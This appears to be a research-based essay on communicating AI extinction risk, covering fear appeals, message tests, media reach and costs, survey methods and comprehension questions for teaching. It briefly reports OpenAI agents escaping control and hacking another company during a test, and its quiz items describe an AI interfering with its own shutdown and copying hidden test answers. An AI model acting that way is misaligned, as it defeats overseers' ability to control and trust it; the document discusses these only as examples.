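Johanna asks readers to treat these results with caution. It was her first study of the kind, she had one summer to write it, and she says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses. Testing more outcomes makes it more likely that some will look significant by chance. She wrote all three articles herself to keep them similar, but with only one for each tone, a single striking example in the fearful article could have produced the difference. She also asked participants which emotions they felt, but those who already wanted a pause may have been more likely to feel afraid.

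Research on other dangers broadly agrees with her results. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on messages meant to frighten people, many of them about health. These messages had a modest effect in the intended direction, and a larger one when they told people what they could do. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

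A classic experiment shows how specific the advice accompanying a frightening message should be. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and were asked to work out when they could go. About 28% of the students with the map got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those without it, and the more frightening booklet made no difference. The numbers were tiny, so the percentages are rough. But a vaccination also removes the danger of tetanus quickly, and nobody can offer a frightened listener a similar remedy for the danger from AI.

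### Helping people who are frightened

Knowing more about AI does not necessarily make people less afraid. Daniel Roher spent almost three years interviewing experts for *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 2026 documentary he began when he was about to become a father. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) reports that in October he told an interviewer he was "really scared" and struggling not to let what he had learned take over his life.

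Climate change gives some idea of how common such distress might become. In a 2021 survey by Caroline Hickman and her colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The survey can't show that warnings caused the distress, because young people may also have been reacting to floods and fires. But worry so widespread is a reason to plan for it before publishing anything.

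The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that supports the documentary and whose founders appear in it, planned for what viewers might do after watching. On its web page *The AI Doc*, the group asks them "what now?" and offers a discussion guide, a report setting out seven principles for laws and product design, and a movement to join. Frightened viewers who don't share the group's politics will find only the discussion guide useful.

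A speaker can help some people just by repeating the estimates. After an hour of hearing how AI might kill everyone, a listener may go home thinking that it will, so the speaker should mention that the median answer in the 2023 survey of researchers was 5%. The speaker shouldn't claim that the experts have the problem under control, because many of them say they don't.

The tetanus experiment suggests offering listeners who want to act one small task with a time and a place. Instead of the vague "Contact your representative", the speaker should give them the number of a bill, the date of the vote and the office's telephone number, along with the best argument against the bill. The speaker should also say that nobody has to do anything tonight. A listener who has stopped sleeping needs to talk to a friend or a doctor more than to read about AI.

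### Extinction, jobs or children

Extinction came last in an October 2025 test of messages about AI. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk; the communications agency Blue State; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

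Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The researchers wanted to know what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Jobs was the highest-scoring theme and children came second, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. In a test this small, the wording of a single message can greatly affect a theme's score. Mental health did badly largely because of one line about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that line, respondents would have picked the theme's messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. A clumsy extinction message could have lowered the score for existential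 risk in the same way.

A message scored well if respondents preferred it to the others on the screen, but the test didn't measure whether anyone signed a petition. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in a hundred to sign and one about extinction would persuade 10. If respondents judged this correctly, they would keep choosing the jobs message, although the extinction message works nearly as well. The jobs messages may also be less effective in practice than their scores indicate. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought retraining was their own responsibility.

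This ranking is compatible with Johanna's results. Her articles raised support for regulation compared with reading nothing, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages only with one another.

The paper explains the ranking partly by people's avoidance of reminders of their own death. This is its weakest argument, and the paper acknowledges that there is no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. When 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment in this area with more than 2,000 people, thinking about death did not make participants defend their view of the world more strongly. A more plausible explanation is that people find it hard to care about an event unlike anything they know. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old had killed himself after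 talking to a chatbot.

Since the alarm of autumn 2026, it is no longer safe to say that warnings about catastrophe fail to hold the public's attention. The search data for this part of the argument end in September 2025. Since then, most Americans have followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, and far more people name AI unprompted as a cause of extinction. People can also now point to a real case of AI agents escaping their makers' control.

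The ABC poll in October 2026 still found that far more people saw a high risk of job losses than of extinction. If someone repeated the test now, jobs would probably still rank above extinction, though extinction might not come last. A new test would take only a couple of days to field and should include a message about the OpenAI agents.

### Whether extinction stories distract from other harms

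In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disagrees with them and describes this as an attempt to push the subject aside. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords had a similar worry about policymakers but did not rule out catastrophe.

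Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be consistent across topics.

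Extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in every group thought these harms were more likely than extinction.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harms would be smaller, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third and largest experiment, the same question produced a slight difference in the other direction, which chance could easily explain. The result from the second experiment was therefore probably a fluke, but it is why Hoes and Gilardi say only that they found no consistent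 evidence of distraction.

Participants answered immediately after reading a few headlines, and could worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. An editor with one front page, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself says in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study that distraction does not happen "automatically". A speaker therefore need not fear that mentioning extinction will make her audience stop caring about deepfakes, but she can't use the study to dismiss a bias researcher who has lost a grant.

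### Leading with jobs when the real worry is extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with harms people already care about, then turning public support into rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Their example is suicides linked to chatbots. Concern about these deaths could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for harm, which would also help protect against more dangerous systems.

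*From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, concludes that this strategy creates the conditions for successful regulation. The full paper, however, warns that the campaign could lead only to age limits on chatbots.

The strategy is honest only if the proposal would help with the harm the speaker talks about. Suppose a woman who mainly fears extinction tells a parents' meeting about chatbots that have harmed children, and asks the parents to sign a petition for a law that makes companies test their products before release. The law would protect children, so her appeal is honest. Then she tells a union meeting about layoffs in call centres and asks the members to sign the same petition. Testing whether a model might escape human control wouldn't save call-centre jobs, so she is using the members' fear of unemployment to get their support for something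 else.

Campaigners who stress their audience's concerns instead of their own can reply that everyone does this. A politician who worries about climate change talks about fuel bills, and few people call him a liar if insulation lowers the bills. Campaigners might also say that a listener who cares about jobs is free to support a good law for his own reasons.

That defence justifies the choice of opening, but not hiding the main concern. If the speaker believes there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone in the room, the audience would surely want to know. The argument that people have a right to be warned applies to her too. Hiding the concern is also risky, because a hostile journalist could find the strategy in a public paper, and about a quarter of Americans already think AI leaders' warnings are marketing.

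A speaker could say at the start, "I got into this because I'm afraid AI could end the human race. I also think it will cost some of you your jobs, and I'd like to talk about that tonight." Nobody has measured how many listeners this would put off, but it would at least let them judge her proposals knowing her motives.

Teachers don't have this problem. The message test measured what might move people to act, so its results don't give teachers a reason to replace a lesson on extinction with one on jobs.

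### What each medium delivers

In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a video that retells *AI 2027*. The charity expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views, and by December 2025 the video had 8.9 million. The charity put the cost at about $160,000, including some 450 hours of staff time, or 11 cents per hour of viewing. A 30-second advertisement in the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached about 120 million people, which comes to a million hours of viewing at $8 an hour, excluding the cost of making the advertisement.

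The charity's second video, about xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more than the first and had 2.7 million views, and each hour of viewing cost about 40 cents. Both videos were successes, and a speaker with the same budget shouldn't expect to match them. The first had the advantages of a famous story, a professional film producer, and a newsletter that went to half a million people.

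Viewing time can be cheap even if viewers learn little. The average view of the first video lasted about nine and a half minutes, less than a third of its length. The charity admits that it has little idea who watched or whether watching changed anyone's behaviour. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. If so, the equivalent of one hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33.

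Comparisons between channels are even less certain. A 2025 ranking weighted viewing time by the quality of the audience and the message, then divided by cost. One creator's short clips scored 18, but he got 389 after correcting the figures for his viewers and costs. The ranking's compiler disputed his costs, and many of the quality weights were one person's opinion.

The figures for *The AI Doc* are more independent. The film took $1.27 million in two weeks at 786 American cinemas, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 people. If they all stayed for the full 104 minutes, they would have watched for about 180,000 hours, roughly an eighth of the total for the *AI 2027* video. Fortune (2026) reports that *Melania*, a film about the president's wife, had the best opening weekend for a documentary in 14 years, apart from concert films. It took about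 $7 million, more than ten times as much as *The AI Doc* on its opening weekend.

After opening in cinemas, the film moved to streaming services, including Netflix. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" can now see it conveniently. This figure counts subscribers, most of whom will not watch the film.

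A film about AI takes so long to make that the subject changes before anyone sees it. WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026) reports that the team hoped to finish in about a year and took almost three. One producer said the film was out of date the minute they started. The *AI 2027* video, by comparison, took nine weeks. But the film team interviewed more than 40 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and few video makers could get all of those interviews.

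News reaches more people than either, and giving an interview takes time but no money. But a reporter chooses which sentence to quote, and an editor writes the headline, so a qualification is more likely to disappear. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a study of Americans and Dutch people that predates these videos, found that people generally considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels. However, people who seek out a particular presenter may well trust him more than they trust a newspaper.

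Open letters reach most people through the news. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues call it the most successful effort of its kind at getting attention, but searches for "AI extinction" peaked when it came out and soon fell back. More than 100,000 people signed a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A letter is good evidence that its signatories are worried, but it leaves out their reasons, so someone else has to explain the argument while people are still paying attention.

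| Medium | Reach | Time per person | Cost | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online video (*AI 2027*) | 8.9 million views by December 2025 | About 9½ minutes a view | About $160,000 | The charity that made it |
| Film in cinemas (*The AI Doc*) | About 106,000 Americans | Up to 104 minutes | Almost three years' work | The Numbers for ticket sales; the audience is an estimate |
| News (calls for a slowdown, 2026) | 69% of American adults | Unknown | Only the speaker's time | A Reuters/Ipsos poll |
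| Open letter (2025 statement) | More than 100,000 signatures | Under a minute to read | Mostly the work of finding signatories | The campaign that organised it |

A speaker who wants people to understand the argument should make a video or write a long article, then try to get it into the news. A letter suits a campaign with well-known supporters and a specific demand. A cinema film makes sense mainly for someone who already has a famous director.

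### Whether warnings advertise AI

The complaint that talk of danger makes AI sound powerful applies to every medium. Flux asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", meaning why the people who profit from AI are leading the warnings about it. One answer it suggests is that talking about a hypothetical threat costs them less than dealing with the harm they are already doing. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a related charge that rich countries' focus on existential risk attracts more investment to the industry at the expense of poorer countries. iTZine's Russian review, *The AI Doc обещает разобрать ИИ, но путается в страхах и оптимизме*, compares the frightening part of *The AI Doc* to a commercial for AI companies.

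*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that the warnings may not have caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and concern about existential risk then grew because companies developed and released AI faster. The paper also points to agreements that restricted what people could say about OpenAI. These covered every kind of harm, which would be odd if the company wanted the public to talk about extinction. The paper concedes that very abstract warnings that dismiss present harms could distract people.

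The experiments partly support both sides. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, as the critics would expect. But Johanna's fearful article increased support for pausing AI development, which an advertisement for AI would be unlikely to do. Neither experiment involved investors, who might respond to the same danger by buying shares in AI companies, so the critics could be right about investors even if they are wrong about the public.

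A speaker can reduce the risk by describing failures as failures. For example, she could say that OpenAI lost control of its own agents during a test and at first didn't know what they had done. It would be equally true to say, "The system was so powerful that it hacked into another company," but that could sound impressive to an investor.

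## Measuring what listeners learned

After a talk about AI risk, a listener may worry more and estimate a higher chance of extinction, yet be unable to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off. Most studies of such talks, articles and videos have measured worry or the estimate, because either takes only one question, and very few have checked whether audiences understood the argument.

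### Five outcomes

| Outcome | How to measure it | What people mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Before mentioning AI, ask for three possible causes of human extinction | Naming AI because a video about it ended a minute ago |
| Concern | "How worried are you about this, from 0 to 10?" | A general dislike of AI |
| Comprehension | Questions about new cases, with answers that advocates and sceptics both accept | The feeling of having learned a lot |
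| Calibrated judgement | Ask how sure people are of each answer, and how their estimate of the risk would change if one of their reasons were false | Moving towards the speaker's own estimate |
| Lasting change | Ask everything again weeks later, without another lesson | Remembering the speaker |

The Alberta viewing data measured attention at most. A teacher can't check how well calibrated students' estimates of extinction are, but she can check how well students judge their own knowledge. If a student is 80% sure of each of ten answers, about eight should be right. If only five are, the lesson has left the student overconfident. The teacher can also ask for the chance of extinction by 2050 and by 2100. Students who give a lower figure for 2100 have not thought the numbers through, because the chance by 2100 includes the chance by 2050.

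People are poor judges of whether they have learned anything. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and skilled human persuaders argued with British adults about policy in writing. The more claims people read, the more they felt they had learned, and this held equally for accurate and inaccurate claims. The Texas students' ratings of their own knowledge may be unreliable for the same reason.

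### The American and Dutch surveys

In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Each group read one article or watched one video about the danger from AI, and answered the same questions before and after. According to *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, participants' mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. In each group, between 26% and 64% of people also moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or added it to the list.

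Videos raised the estimates more than articles did, but they also had different content and speakers. One reader of the results noticed that a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking had done especially well. To find out whether video itself helps, researchers would have to give some people a video and others its transcript.

The surveys had no control group, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have risen without the articles and videos. People who answer a question about extinction, watch a video about it and then see the question again can easily guess which way the researchers expect their answers to change.

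The study also counted any rise in a person's estimate as a success. A man who went from 90% to 95% would count as a success, and so would a man who went from 5% to 80% after a short video. A woman who started at 90%, realised she had been thinking of a film and came down to 30% would count as a failure, although she might be the only one of the three who learned anything. The study therefore couldn't distinguish learning from over-persuasion, which is moving people further than the evidence justifies. The average change has the same problem, because it measures how far people moved and not whether they had good reason to.

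In April 2023, the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items, and also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x risk in the news* shows that the choice of measure can change which item looks more effective. A Fox News video raised the mean estimate of the chance of extinction by about eight points and concern by 0.7, while a *Time* article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy raised the estimate by about four points and concern by 1.3. With 50 people per item, chance could explain these differences.

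### The Harvard event

At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares made his case and Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the audience, 129 answered a survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards. Kestin and Soares asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if AI companies went largely unimpeded, and they could match 89 people's answers across the two surveys. Afterwards, 29 of these people gave a higher answer, six a lower one and 54 the same one. The Munk vote, by contrast, could show only the net change.

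Newcomers moved the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. But people reported their prior knowledge only after the event. Those who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to think they had known little, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were.

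The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by only about 6 points. The two increases differ because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint. The median is the middle person's answer, so it can only jump from one midpoint to the next.

In an imaginary audience of five, the answers are ranges with midpoints of 2.5%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 87.5%. The median is 50% and the mean is 48%. After the talk, the most doubtful person and the middle person each move up one range, to 12.5% and 70%. The median is now 70% and the mean is 54%, although only two of the five changed their answers. The middle person's own estimate may have risen only from 59% to 61%. A headline about a 20-point rise would be accurate about the median but badly mislead most readers.

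Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which sounds like overwhelming proof. It uses only the 35 people who changed their answers. If each was as likely to move down as up, the chance of this exact sequence of ups and downs was 0.5³⁵, or about one in 34 billion. If each instead had a 29-in-35 chance of moving up, the chance of the sequence was about one in 9 million. Dividing the larger probability by the smaller gives the ratio:

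(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ 0.5³⁵ ≈ 3,734

The 29-in-35 chance comes from the results themselves, so no other single figure would fit them better. Calculated the same way, even 20 moves up and 15 down would give a ratio of 1.4 to 1 in favour of a shift. But 3,734 is a large ratio, and it is very unlikely that so many more people moved up than down by luck.

The ratio doesn't show why they moved. It would be the same if Soares's arguments had convinced them, if they had wanted to agree with the people around them, or if he had frightened them with a false rumour. Kestin and Soares think that keeping the answers anonymous reduced the social pressure but didn't remove it. The 40 people who answered only the first survey might also have moved differently.

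Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. His involvement doesn't make the counts wrong, but someone with no stake in the result should run the next study. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of the matched group already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Everyone attended the same event, so the study can't show whether Kestin's counterarguments made the audience more cautious or made Soares more convincing. Giving half the audience a version without the counterarguments would have helped to answer this.

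Confidence also rose, with the largest increase, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as evidence that people had updated their beliefs. But the experiments on easy explanations suggest that people would probably also feel surer after merely hearing a clear and persuasive speaker. The survey had no comprehension questions to separate these two explanations.

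### Asking people whether they changed

The most striking result comes from the shortest lesson, which took about three minutes. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave one of four short texts about AI risk to each of 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family and 80 of them paid participants. Afterward, 79% said the material had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were "much more concerned".

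Wilson calls this confirmation that short lessons can change people's views. But he had no control group, and he asked about concern only after people had read the text. His friends presumably knew what he hoped to find. The larger problem is that his question requires people to work out what they think now, remember or imagine what they would have thought without the text, and report the difference.

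When asked whether something changed their opinion, people often report their present opinion instead. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020) gives the example of a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Alabama. The pollsters asked whether allegations of sexual misconduct had made voters more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Most of them probably just wanted to say they supported him. In the same way, someone who has worried about AI for years may say that a text about its risks made her more concerned, even if it didn't.

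Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current opinion, then asking how they would have answered if they hadn't known the information. People can guess wrongly about the second question, but in Graham and Coppock's experiments, their answers were closer to the effect found by random assignment than answers to a direct question about change. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes an experiment about a new COVID variant in which 39% of people reported becoming more concerned when asked directly, but only 17% gave answers showing increased concern when asked the two questions.

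Asking for an estimate both before and after the lesson also gives less dramatic results. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls that did this, in which each person saw one argument that AI threatens humanity. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. The 20% is far below Wilson's 79%, but the polls don't refute his result because they used different texts and questions.

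In the first of these polls, each argument came with counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. By the Harvard method, that is a likelihood ratio of about 39 to 1 in favour of a downward shift. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Comparing these rounds is the closest thing to a test of one-sided versus two-sided explanations of AI risk, but each round had different participants, who were not randomly assigned to a version. The counterarguments also came last, whereas at Harvard Soares usually spoke last.

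AI Impacts also included a mock argument that AI might contribute a great deal to producing music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it gives no reason to expect human extinction. A speaker who asks "Did you find that convincing?" therefore learns very little from a yes. People also gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem more acceptable, and they changed their answers more often with a slider.

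### How long effects last

None of these studies checked whether the effects lasted. According to Georgiadis's summary, earlier research found that about half of such effects tend to persist, but half persisting after a week is a very different result from half persisting after a year.

The best evidence comes from political persuasion. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people from their experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. AI had moved their opinions by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. Human persuaders had moved them by 7.3 points, of which 0.4 remained, too little to distinguish from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to a chatbot remained after a month.

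If the 6.8-point rise in estimates of extinction risk in the American and Dutch surveys faded at the same rates, it would have shrunk to between 2.4 and 2.9 points after a month and to about one point by the later follow-up. It may have faded more slowly, because news about AI keeps reminding people of the subject. But it may also have faded faster, because the political studies used conversations, which let people raise their own objections, and reading an article doesn't.

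*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment in which conversations with an AI system made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large 14 days later. This could mean that habits of thinking last longer than opinions on particular issues, or that two weeks is too soon to see a decline. A follow-up test on AI risk should come at least a month after the lesson, ideally with a second at six months.

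Comprehension and concern may also fade at different rates. A student may forget why an AI system could have an unintended goal but still remember that the lecture frightened her. That would be a bad result for the teacher, who can detect it only if both surveys measure comprehension and concern.

### A better test

A better test would randomly assign people to three groups. One group would watch an advocate explain the argument, and another would watch the same advocate explain it along with the main objections. The third would watch a film of the same length about something unrelated, such as undersea cables. Johanna's experiment on fear and hope had a similar control group, but it compared tones and did not compare a one-sided explanation with a two-sided one.

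Before the film, everyone gives an estimate by typing a number from 0 to 100 instead of choosing a range. Afterwards, they give another estimate, rate their concern and answer the comprehension questions, and they repeat all three a month later. Researchers who don't mind which film does better should write the questions and publish their analysis plan before they collect any answers.

Researchers should also keep participants who do badly on the comprehension questions. In their experiment on human-like language, Hou and colleagues left out anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right. This removed 25 of the 200 people who read the human-like article on language models, and 38 of the 200 who read the plain one. If the people removed differ between groups, the groups are no longer fully comparable. A test of explanations should also give a film a lower score if it confuses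 people.

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 6 points between the average estimates of two groups. They assume a standard deviation of 25 points, a measure of how widely individual estimates spread around the average. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The usual formula is

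people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 6² ≈ 272

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the power of the test. Three groups need 816 people.

A 6-point difference is 0.24 standard deviations, which is realistic for a single reading. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* reports an experiment in which 1,000 climate sceptics were randomly assigned to read an article about climate change or an unrelated one. The climate articles raised readers' belief that the problem was urgent by 0.23 standard deviations. An index that combined belief with support for policies, action and donations rose by only 0.072, so a campaign that measures belief may overestimate what people will do.

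However, 272 people per group may be too few for the most interesting comparison, between the two films about AI. If the advocate-only film raises estimates by 6 points more than the unrelated film, and the two-sided film raises them by 3, the two films about AI differ by only 3 points. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, or about 1,090 per group. A follow-up has the same problem. If 40% of a 6-point effect remains after a month, detecting the remaining 2.4 points requires about 1,700 people per group to come back.

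If the estimates people give beforehand correlate with their later estimates at 0.7, taking them into account cuts the required number of participants by about half. Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 for a session that took 38 minutes on average. Paying 816 people at that rate would cost about $13,500, roughly a twelfth of what 80,000 Hours spent on its *AI 2027* video.

A class of 30 is too small for this test. With 15 students in each half, a teacher could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. She is better off using the comprehension questions to find out which step most of her students missed.

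### Questions to test comprehension

A good question describes a case that wasn't in the lesson, so that students can't answer it by repeating a phrase.

| Question | A correct answer |
|---|---|
| A company makes sure that no criminal can use its AI system. Which danger remains? | The system could still pursue a goal that nobody gave it. |
| An AI system that manages a warehouse has no feelings. Why might it still interfere with an engineer who is about to switch it off? | It can't do its job once it is off, unless its training gave enough weight to letting her do it. |
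| The first generation of AI takes 12 months to build, the next 15 and the one after that 19. If this pattern continues, is it an intelligence explosion? | No. Each generation takes longer than the last. |
| Maria thinks AI will improve slowly for a century. Does it follow that AI is safe? | No. People would have more time to prepare, but the system could still have the wrong goal. |
| A model finds the hidden answers to a test and copies them. What does this leave open? | Whether it has a lasting goal or has only learned a trick that scored well on tests. |
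| The median estimate in a survey of researchers is 5%. Does this mean that 5% of them expect extinction? | No. It means that about half of them gave 5% or less. |
| Someone gives each of three steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. What is the chance of all three? | 12.5% |
| State the best objection to the step you find most convincing. | Any answer that a person who holds the objection would accept as a fair statement of it. |

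After each of the first seven questions, students rate their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100%. The group that watched the unrelated film also answers all eight questions, because some people will get several right from general knowledge.

Each group that watched a film about AI needs separate scores for the argument and for the objections. The advocate-only group never heard the objections, so it will probably do worse on the fifth and eighth questions. Comparing the groups on the first four questions is more useful. If the two-sided group does equally well on those, including the objections didn't make the argument harder to follow. If it does worse, the film may have tried to cover too much. The eighth question should be marked by people who don't know which film a student watched, at least one of whom should be a sceptic.
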